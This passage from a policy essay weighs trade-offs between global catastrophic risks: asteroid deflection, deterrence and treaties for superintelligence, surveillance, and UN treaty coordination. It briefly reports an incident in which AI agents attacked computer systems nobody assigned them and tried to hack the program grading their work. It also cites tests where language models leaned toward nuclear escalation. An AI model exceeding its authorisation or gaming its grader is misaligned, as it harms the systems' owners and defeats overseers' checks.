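A rough calculation shows why the effect on war matters so much. If comets account for a quarter of Sagan and Ostro's average of 3,000 deaths a year from large impacts, they account for 750 deaths and asteroids for 2,250. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the large asteroids, and none of those is due to hit the Earth in the next century, so the asteroid share falls to less than 225 and the total to less than 1,000. The calculation generously assumes that nuclear explosives would prevent all of these deaths.

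If keeping the explosives raised the annual probability of a nuclear war that killed a billion people by one in a million, the added risk would cancel this benefit. If accidental nuclear war has the 0.9% annual probability that Tang and Kemp cited, a rise to 0.9001% would be enough. If the explosives instead strengthened deterrence and lowered the probability by the same amount, the total benefit would double.

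Including asteroids a few hundred metres across could make the benefit several times larger, but a tiny change in the probability of nuclear war would still be enough to offset it. Nobody can estimate that probability precisely enough to detect such a change. More accurate asteroid data will therefore not settle the matter, and the decision depends largely on whether someone thinks nuclear weapons prevent more harm than they cause.

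Some people would give asteroids extra weight because an impact could end civilisation. Sagan and Ostro replied that other dangers could do the same, including engineered diseases and runaway warming. Nuclear war could too, so the argument gives extra weight to nuclear war as well as to asteroids.

### The power to aim an asteroid

Sagan and Ostro were more concerned about a different countervailing risk, which is that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a passing one towards it. This problem, known as the *deflection dilemma*, also applies to non-nuclear methods, at least if they are powerful enough.

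Only some asteroids could be used as weapons, because the push needed has to be small enough to be practical. Sagan and Ostro estimated that, of the roughly 100 known asteroids about a kilometre across, only one a century would pass close enough. One of the best candidates was 1991 OA, which explosions totalling about 60 megatons could direct into the Earth in 2070. They estimated that there are about 2,000 asteroids of this size in total, so if the same proportion were suitable, a complete catalogue would provide one every five years. The surveys that protect the Earth from natural impacts therefore also make it easier to find an asteroid to use as a weapon, though only for a country that can move it.

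They acknowledged that many countries would be watching such an asteroid and might notice repeated explosions. But governments might not share their data, and an attacker might hide the blasts behind the asteroid. They worried more about a leader whom retaliation would not deter, such as Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure in 1945. They thought misuse was probably much more likely than a natural impact, but gave no estimate.

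Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* takes the opposite view, and notes that during the Cold War people sometimes called the idea "Ivan's Hammer". There are good reasons to doubt that a government would choose such a weapon. It would take years to arrive, a small error would make it miss or hit the wrong country, and a large enough impact would also devastate the attacker. A country with the necessary rockets and warheads could destroy an enemy's cities in less than an hour. These arguments apply less to someone who wants to kill everyone, the case Sagan and Ostro feared most.

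Sagan and Ostro recommended finding dangerous asteroids now and developing deflection only when one turned out to be on a collision course. They argued that almost nothing would be lost by waiting, since the warning would probably be decades or more. The argument is persuasive for large asteroids, which astronomers have nearly finished cataloguing, but weaker for objects found with little warning. Sagan and Ostro accepted that their policy would leave the Earth undefended against comets, but thought that a system able to stop comets would be beyond the world's means and would create even less acceptable risks.

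Better detection can also reduce the risk of mistaken retaliation. An asteroid can explode with the force of a nuclear weapon, and a government might mistake the blast for an attack. GCRI reports seven past events that could have caused such a mistake, including a 173-kiloton explosion over the Bering Sea in 2018, though none led to a conflict. Better detection lets astronomers warn armed forces about an approaching object and gives more time for non-nuclear deflection. It is therefore the closest thing to a risk-superior option here, even though it adds to the list of asteroids that someone might misuse.

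### What surveys have asked

Baum's conclusion about nuclear deflection is one researcher's judgement. A survey could show whether other experts agree, and UN bodies have run large surveys on global risks. The *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025) draws on responses from more than 1,100 people in government, business, universities and civil society across 136 countries. The UN invited people with professional experience of risk but did not require specialist knowledge of any particular danger. Respondents rated the likelihood and severity of 28 risks on scales from 1 to 7, and the UN combined the two ratings into a measure of importance.

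"Climate change inaction" came first, weapons of mass destruction 16th, AI and other frontier technologies 17th, geoengineering disasters 26th and "space-based events" last. Respondents also thought international institutions were least prepared for space-based events, rating their preparedness 3.6 out of 7, compared with an average of 4.3 for all risks. Mineur and colleagues, by contrast, consider the warning arrangements for asteroids unusually good. Respondents may have been thinking of solar storms or satellites, or may not have known about those arrangements. The scores are good evidence of what respondents believe but weak evidence of how well prepared institutions are.

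The UN then asked each person about five risks chosen at random, so each risk went to roughly 200 people. For each one, it asked which other risk was most likely to cause it, which would most worsen its effects, and which was most likely to result from it. People could name only one risk in each answer, so the results could miss links that many considered real but secondary. UN analysts used the answers to map the connections between risks. Geopolitical tensions had the most connections, and their link with large-scale war was the strongest.

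The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, had earlier studied how hazards grow into catastrophes. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) used 254 survey responses from experts, who considered which of 302 listed hazards could escalate to a global scale and how. It identified ten, including nuclear winter, deadly pandemics and international armed conflict. Respondents pointed out that climate change and AI were missing from the list. Near-Earth objects were among the 302 hazards but not among the ten.

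The ten hazards were the ones respondents agreed on most, so the selection doesn't measure how dangerous each one is. All 26 people who answered about international armed conflict said it could escalate, while opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. Stauffer and colleagues recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing, but they did not ask respondents whether those actions might increase other risks.

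The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed more than 1,300 experts in August and September 2025 about 33 risks. It counts a risk as global if it would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, so many of the 33 fall well short of a global catastrophe. When respondents chose the top risk for 2026, 18% picked "geoeconomic confrontation" (using trade, finance and technology as weapons) and 14% picked armed conflict between states. The report also discusses how risks are linked.

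All three surveys covered how risks arise or connect, but not how action against one risk would change another. The UN asked who should act on each risk and what hindered action, with "weak governance or coordination mechanisms" among the possible answers, but not what side effects the action might have. Its list of risks includes "climate change inaction" and "geoengineering disasters", so respondents could say that failing to cut emissions might lead to a geoengineering disaster, but not that building nuclear power stations might spread nuclear weapons. A map of linked risks can't show such trade-offs, because they depend on which action a government chooses.

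Interviews about geoengineering came closer. Benjamin Sovacool, Chad Baum (not Seth Baum) and Sean Low interviewed more than 100 experts for *Risk–risk governance in a low-carbon future* (2023). They asked what risks and trade-offs might arise from each of 20 technologies, ten for removing greenhouse gases from the air and ten for reflecting sunlight. They grouped the trade-offs into three kinds: institutional and governance, technological and environmental, and behavioural and temporal.

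The interviews produced a broad list of possible side effects, including political ones that a climate model would miss. They did not produce probabilities or show that any of the dangers named was large. Interviewers could use the same approach for other catastrophes, for example by asking specialists in planetary defence and nuclear weapons whether keeping nuclear explosives for asteroids would raise or lower the chance of nuclear war. Few people currently know both subjects. In 2019 Seth Baum attended a planetary defence conference and then a meeting on the NPT, and he reports that each group treated him as an expert on the other's subject.

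## Strategic analysis: restraining AI and relying on it

No government has yet bombed a rival's data centre to stop an AI project, and no AI system has caused a global catastrophe. The evidence on AI trade-offs therefore consists of arguments and scenarios, which are only as reliable as their premises. Researchers can check some premises now, such as how many chips a large training run needs, but not others, such as how a nuclear-armed government would respond to an attack on its data centres.

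The greatest fear is of *superintelligence*, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a system pursued goals its makers did not intend, people might be unable to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those surveyed, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

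There has been at least one small warning, which Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. According to his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that a similar swarm with the abilities he expects in 6–12 months could take over the whole internet.

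### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will not let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. A rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate all other states, so they have reason to disable the project in either case. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

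The proposed responses escalate in steps. A state's spies first read the AI developers' messages, and then its hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training run. If that fails, the state openly launches cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, and then missile strikes. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. The hope is that the threat alone will be enough. Here, AI catastrophe is the target risk and war between nuclear powers is the countervailing risk.

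In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take deterrence seriously but doubt that it would be stable. The table shows the case for deterrence alongside their main doubts.

| Premise | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can find the dangerous project | Satellites can see large data centres, and AI companies are easy to spy on | A government may pick the wrong data centre |
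| Sabotage short of missiles can stop it | Most companies cannot keep out a skilled state | Defences may improve until only missiles work |
| The target will hold back | Neither side wants a wider war | Both sides must already believe the threat |
| Stopping large projects stops progress | The most advanced training needs thousands of chips | Better chips and algorithms reduce the need for large data centres |

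If defences against cyberattacks improve, a state that wants to stop its rival has to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles at another nuclear power's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, but that judgement depends on cyberattacks continuing to work.

Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour quiet sabotage because it does little diplomatic damage, and they note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide it. But a threat deters only people who know about it, so undetected sabotage can slow one project without discouraging the next. The same unpredictability might also lead a government to suspect sabotage when its training run failed for ordinary reasons.

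They recommend that governments tell one another how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish everyday AI services from dangerous projects. These steps would reduce deaths and mistakes, but they would not solve the basic difficulty that the threatened state decides for itself how to answer a strike.

Threats against the chip supply could escalate too. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island, so a blockade or an attack on the factories could bring the United States and China into direct conflict. Even peaceful restrictions carry some danger. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to restrain it, and Japan's leaders decided to fight before their reserves ran out. AI chips are less vital today than oil was to Japan, but they would become more vital if governments came to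 believe that national survival depended on AI.

### What a treaty would need

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on with its own work. Scher and colleagues try to address this problem with a draft treaty that includes inspections. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

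The draft bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, which would rule out new models on the scale of several that companies had released by 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips in a monitored building. Because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more chips, the draft also restricts some research. A council that starts with the United States and China would run the system.

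Against states that refuse to join, the draft treaty would first use sanctions and export controls, and ultimately disrupt their AI projects. A treaty therefore keeps the threat of force but makes its use less likely, because inspectors can clear up false suspicions and members agree in advance on what counts as a violation. How much it helps depends partly on how quickly a cheating state could get ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* and the draft treaty both assume there would be time to react, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that if AI systems can already do AI research, this "breakout time" may be very short even with few chips. Governments might then have to delete their most capable systems, and checking that a rival has deleted every copy looks hard.

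Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without binding others, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A voluntary pause by one country is therefore the form of restraint that carries the least risk of war, but it also gains the least time.

### The danger of racing

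An unrestrained AI race could also lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and a government that expected to lose an AI race would have a similar motive to strike first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add three ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Autonomous weapons could attack command centres too quickly for anyone to respond. Better intelligence could reveal the locations of submarines and mobile missiles, so that a first strike might destroy them all. AI advice could shorten the time leaders take to decide, leaving less time for a hotline call. Even if none of these capabilities worked, an adversary who believed they did might become nervous. A race makes each danger worse by leaving less time to negotiate.

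They conclude that deterrence and racing both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but they cannot say which raises it more. Suppose the chance of a major war over some period is 1% if nobody races, 3% in a race, and 4% if each side threatens the other's data centres. The threats add one percentage point compared with the race, which could be worth accepting if they cut the AI risk by two. They add three points compared with an agreed limit that keeps the risk of war at 1%. Critics who compare restraint with a peaceful world overstate the risk it adds if the actual alternative is a race.

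Whether countries can agree on a limit depends on their incentives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each outcome a rough value, where higher is better. The first number in each cell is for country A and the second for country B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is no longer the dominant choice, since a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But on these numbers it also loses nothing, and it does better by racing if the rival races, so even a small doubt about the rival would lead a cautious government to race. A penalty worth one unit for any country that races would reverse this, because holding back would then never be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call for verification and strong penalties, and on their own figures restraint could hardly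 survive without them.

The figures are invented to represent a judgement, so they prove nothing about real governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no such race was yet under way, and that talking about a race could start one.

### Talks and pacing in 2026

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held a dialogue on AI in September, while President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. Days later they agreed to continue it, with the next session due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), also promised a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent some mistaken retaliation, since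 a government whose training run had failed could question the other government first.

The US and Chinese presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at the Shenzhen summit in November, just after the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). These announcements do not cap what either country may build.

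Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and that democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, then seek coordination with China. His late-November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law for American companies. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and resident evaluators, and let the government block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

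A domestic law of this kind does not threaten other countries' data centres, so it should add little to the risk of war. However, Amodei pairs it with export controls on chips, which put pressure on China. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. Both could be right, because the precautions that the lead leaves time for may still be too brief to make superintelligence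 safe.

Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the automation of nearly all office work by only 3.5 to 5 months, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he belongs to. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds a similar delay for superintelligence, but it uses the same group's model, so it does not independently confirm his estimate. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

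### What a delay costs

Delaying superintelligence leaves people exposed to every other danger for longer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished *state risks*, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from *step risks*, which come with a particular transition. Asteroid impact is a state risk, because the cumulative chance of a collision grows with each century. The launch of a superintelligence that might escape control is a step risk, and waiting does not increase it. If a safely built superintelligence could prevent pandemics and wars, waiting would postpone that protection.

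Suppose other causes bring a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, or about 1% over ten years. A ten-year delay is then worth it only if it cuts the AI risk by roughly one percentage point or more. The required cut is much larger if the other risks grow during the delay, for example because existing AI tools make it easier to engineer a pathogen. The table assumes that the AI risk would be 10% without a delay, and that a successful launch would end the other risks.

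| Annual risk from other causes | Chance of catastrophe during a ten-year delay | AI risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.5% |

Which row applies depends on what the delay covers. The world could stay near the first row if a pause also stops companies from improving tools with dangerous uses, but could move towards the last row if the pause covers only superintelligence. At the lowest rate, the 126-day delay would add only about 0.03 percentage points of risk, so it could be worthwhile even if it made AI only slightly safer.

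Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which Bostrom summarises in a later paper, treats the choice as one of timing. In the model, the best time to launch is when the annual percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the annual level of other risks. With an AI risk of 10% and other risks of 0.1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than 0.09 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

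These results depend heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would remove the other risks. If it only halved them, a delay would do half as much harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a related view, that every problem except controlling AI can wait because an aligned superintelligence will solve the rest. This view would be a poor reason to neglect pandemics or nuclear weapons now, since either could cause a catastrophe before any superintelligence exists.

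Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours launching much sooner because he also counts ordinary deaths. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of about 1,400 more years. On these assumptions, launching at once increases life expectancy unless the chance of annihilation exceeds 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that limit would fall to 33%.

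Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. That is some 620 million deaths over ten years, or more than 7% of the present population, so on this view a decade's delay does several times as much harm as the 0.1% example suggests. But this compares a catastrophe with ordinary deaths, rather than with another global catastrophic risk. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom notes that when they are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction, a result he published in 2003.

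For many of the settings Bostrom considers, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, rather than to launch as fast as possible. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the general position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Part of the disagreement is about consent, since a few companies or governments would be accepting the gamble for everyone. Calculations of average life expectancy cannot settle that question.

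### AI as a remedy for other risks

GCRI's summary of Seth Baum's work on asteroids lists advanced AI among the risk-risk trade-offs, because AI could reduce many dangers while creating new ones. For example, software that predicts how a virus will behave can help scientists design a vaccine against a pandemic, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But similar knowledge could help someone make a germ more dangerous.

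Hendrycks and colleagues judge that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. This is plausible, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to make a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies train models to refuse harmful requests and guard the files that contain the models, as firms selling synthetic DNA screen their orders. But refusals can also obstruct honest researchers. Giving verified laboratories fuller access, while restricting everyone else's, would preserve more of the medical benefit and comes closest to a risk-superior option. This approach doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw the copies.

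AI could also help to prevent an accidental nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A better system might not have raised the alarm. But genuine attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a real attack happens once in 1,000 years, and a system examines 1,000 ambiguous signals a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. On average, it will raise 100 false alarms for every real attack.

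Greater accuracy can increase the danger if people trust the system too much. If AI cut false alarms from one in ten years to one in a hundred, but leaders became twenty times as likely to act on each, the risk of a mistaken launch would double. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite tests by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Newer models have since replaced those models, so the result doesn't show how current systems behave, but it is a reason to test them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge that reliable AI advice could make leaders less likely to blunder into war.

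Keeping AI out of the launch decision preserves much of the benefit of using AI, since software can still check sensor data for errors. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that rule, an officer could still accept whatever the software recommends, especially with only minutes to decide.

The trade-off with climate change is easier to measure. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly double the current amount, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). If coal plants supplied the extra 500 terawatt-hours, they would emit about 0.46 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2% of recent emissions from fossil fuels. Gas plants would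 emit about 0.2 billion tonnes. Even if the coal plants ran at that level from 2030 to 2100, they would add only about 0.015°C of warming.

AI could offset this by making power grids, buildings and factories slightly more efficient, or by speeding up research on batteries. It could also increase emissions by helping companies find and extract more oil. Demand may keep growing after 2030, so the small figure could rise. Powering data centres with low-carbon electricity would reduce the harm directly, but it would bring back the proliferation problem if a country built its first nuclear reactors to do so. On present projections, electricity use is a much weaker reason to restrain AI than misuse or loss of control.

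### Enforcement and tyranny

Limits on a dangerous technology need someone with the power to enforce them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explores how much power that would take. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but humanity might one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, the world would now have about 800 such people.

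Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every small group from doing harm or dependably solve global problems together, and some people would cause destruction on purpose. His remedies include highly effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. In the most extreme version of this policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. Bostrom says survival might require this in some possible worlds, but he does not propose it as a policy for today, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use such a system.

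Critics object that preventing a possible catastrophe this way would probably lead to tyranny, because a government that could find every secret laboratory could also find every dissident. GCRI likewise says that global government could improve cooperation but raise the risk of repressive totalitarianism. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a worldwide tyranny would last longer than past ones, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or flee to.

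Whether to accept surveillance that prevents catastrophes but could lead to tyranny depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is. Suppose, using invented figures, that surveillance cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% but brought a 0.05% annual chance of permanent tyranny. Over a century, it would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 8.6 percentage points and create a 4.9% chance of tyranny. That would be a bad trade for anyone who thought permanent tyranny more than about 1.8 times as bad as the catastrophe. Many people would think so if the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity and the survivors could rebuild.

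The argument for surveillance of everyone also holds only if individuals can use the technology alone. They cannot yet do so with the most advanced AI, because it needs thousands of expensive chips. Inspectors can therefore watch the buildings that house the chips rather than private homes. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the risk is smaller than on the current path.

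That advantage could shrink as algorithms improve. The draft treaty allows groups of 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. If each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If better algorithms could achieve the same result with a tenth of the computation, the chips would need only about ten weeks. Inspectors would then have to lower the limits, look for smaller groups of chips and watch more closely what researchers publish. The longer a ban lasts, the closer its enforcement may come to the surveillance that Bostrom described.

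An unrestrained AI race could also lead to tyranny. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the winner could use AI surveillance to build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Concentrated power is therefore a danger with or without restraint, and the comparison depends on who would control the enforcement and what could stop them from abusing it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic, which proposes slowing the race, is currently winning it. A public regulator would answer the objection to self-policing, but other countries would still have no say. The draft treaty's council, in its first form, would have the same problem, because the United States and China would make the decisions between them.

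The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while making laboratories more open and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Spreading power would make it harder for one government or company to dominate the rest, but inspectors would have more projects to watch, and more actors could break an agreement to delay.

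## What happens now when two regimes collide: treaty law and the record of UN coordination

If two laws of one country conflict, a court can decide which applies and parliament can rewrite them. Conflicts between treaties are harder to resolve because states have no common parliament, as the legal commentary *Article 30* explains. States have some rules for conflicting treaties, and the UN system has several bodies meant to coordinate its agencies.

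### Rules for contradictory promises

The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how states make, interpret and end treaties. Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject. If a treaty specifies that it gives way to another, the other prevails. Otherwise, when all members of the earlier treaty have also joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible with the later. When membership differs, the later treaty prevails between two states that have joined both, while two states that share only one treaty follow that one. *Successive Treaties*, a textbook chapter by a former British government lawyer, calls these rules residual, meaning that lawyers turn to them when a treaty has no clause on the point and interpretation has not resolved the conflict.

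Suppose some states signed a treaty obliging them to use a nuclear explosion against an asteroid heading for Earth, although the Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids such explosions in space. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the newer treaty would apply between states that had joined both, but the test ban would still govern their obligations to any state that had joined only the ban. A country that fired the device to comply with the new treaty would therefore breach the test ban, and Article 30 does not excuse that breach.

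Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations, including the duty to carry out binding Security Council decisions, prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. After the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, Libya argued that a 1971 aviation treaty allowed it to try the suspects itself. The Council ordered Libya to hand them over, and in 1992 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in a preliminary ruling that the order took priority. The Council could probably authorise an asteroid mission in the same way, unless one of its five permanent members vetoed it.

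Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention may remove a contradiction between two treaties before anyone has to choose between them. It requires people interpreting a treaty to consider "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". How much this helps depends on who "the parties" are. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruling on European restrictions on genetically modified crops read the phrase to mean all WTO members. The United States and some other members had not joined a treaty on the safety of such crops, so the panel concluded that it did not have to consider that treaty.

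Koskenniemi (2006), in *Fragmentation of International Law*, objected that hardly any two large treaties have identical members, so under the panel's reading the article would almost never apply. He thought it should apply if the states in the dispute had joined both treaties. He wrote the study for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that worked on the subject from 2002 to 2006. The commission's study group also adopted 42 conclusions, which advise lawyers to interpret overlapping rules, as far as possible, so that a state can obey them all. The commission took note of the conclusions, but no treaty followed (United Nations, *Fragmentation of international law*).

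### Lawful actions with harmful side effects

These rules help choose between conflicting obligations, but a risk-risk trade-off usually involves no such conflict. The Paris Agreement requires each member to prepare a plan for its emissions but doesn't prescribe the technology, and the NPT allows enrichment under safeguards. A government can therefore comply fully with both treaties while moving closer to a bomb, so a judge would have no conflict to resolve. Most of the countries that switched to HFCs faced no conflict between their obligations either.

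Koskenniemi recognised that one treaty can frustrate the aims of another even when a state can obey both, and he read "the same subject" broadly enough to cover treaties that undermine each other. But even a broader reading of Article 30 would produce the wrong kind of answer, because the article generally gives priority to the later treaty. The Paris Agreement was adopted 47 years after the NPT, but that is no reason to think that warming is more dangerous than nuclear war. The commission's study group chose to focus on the substance of legal rules, so it offered little advice on how institutions should work together.

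States can write rules about side effects, and a few treaties contain good ones. Under Article 195 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states fighting marine pollution must not move the damage elsewhere or "transform one type of pollution into another". The convention's tribunal advised in 2024 that geoengineering at sea would breach this article if it had that effect. The article is close to a legal ban on what Graham and Wiener call risk transfer and risk transformation. But it covers only the marine environment, and as a flat prohibition it gives no guidance when the new harm is much smaller than the old one.

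The Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants handles a trade-off between pollution and disease more flexibly, through an exception that its members regularly review. They restricted the insecticide DDT, which builds up in animals and people, but allowed countries to spray it against disease-carrying insects under WHO guidance where they have no safe, effective and affordable alternative. At least every three years, the members consult the WHO about whether countries still need DDT.

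The Nagoya Protocol also makes some allowance for its effect on disease control. Its members must give "due regard" to health emergencies when they write their access laws, but this duty sets no deadline for releasing a sample, so it does not prevent delays on its own. The protocol does not apply where a specialised agreement on access and benefit-sharing does, provided that agreement is consistent with the protocol's aims. A finished annex to the Pandemic Agreement could therefore replace one-to-one negotiations over virus samples.

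Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, also imposes a more general duty. A country must take reasonable care to prevent activities under its control from causing significant environmental harm to others. In July 2025 the ICJ advised that this duty applies to greenhouse gas emissions. A country whose rainfall changed after a neighbour injected reflective particles might rely on the duty if scientists could show that the injection caused the change. It would be much harder to show that a reactor programme slightly raises the chance of a war in 2060.

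### Four coordination bodies

When the law doesn't settle a trade-off, someone has to notice it and persuade the members of at least one regime to act. Four UN arrangements come closest to having that job.

| Body | Task | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB) | Brings together the heads of 31 organisations to align their policies and management | Each head answers to a separate governing body |
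| Joint Liaison Group | Exchanges information and looks for joint work among the climate, biodiversity and desertification conventions | Consists of secretariat staff and treaty officers, who cannot change the treaties |
| Shared secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions | Runs meetings, advice and technical help for three treaties on chemicals and waste | Each treaty's members take their own decisions |
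| UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) | Acts as the UN system's focal point for reducing disaster risk | Monitors and advises under a voluntary framework |

The CEB dates from 1946 and took its present name in 2001. The Secretary-General chairs it, and it normally meets twice a year. Its members include the heads of the IAEA, the WHO and UNEP, so it already brings together the right people to discuss several of the trade-offs. The heads of the climate treaty's secretariat and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons are not members.

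The CEB's High-level Committee on Programmes, made up of senior officials from the same organisations, does much of the policy work. It has set up a working group on AI and prepared a framework for analysing risk and resilience, which the CEB endorsed in 2017. The framework encourages agencies to consider several hazards together but gives none of them the power to stop another's programme.

There is little independent evidence about how well the CEB resolves conflicts. Its annual reports list strategies and guidance that agencies have agreed, but they seldom show an agency changing a policy because it harmed another agency's work. In 2008 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects organisations across the system, reviewed environmental governance. It found that fragmentation, specialisation and the lack of a holistic approach had weakened the whole framework, and it asked the Secretary-General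 to propose a clear division of labour among development agencies, UNEP and the environmental treaties. The review is old and covers only the environment, but the UN system had already had a coordinating board for six decades by then.

The Joint Liaison Group began work in 2001, and an early conflict between climate and biodiversity shows its limits. In 2003 the climate treaty's members decided how companies could earn Kyoto credits by planting forests in developing countries. They left host countries to judge the risks from invasive species and genetically modified trees. A plantation of fast-growing foreign trees could therefore earn credits for storing carbon while crowding out native wildlife. The secretariats could discuss this in the group, but only the treaty's members could change the rule. In 2010, while designing payments for protecting tropical forests, the members agreed on a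 safeguard against using the payments to replace natural forest. This put the protection in the climate rules, much as the ozone treaty's members later dealt with HFCs in their own rules.

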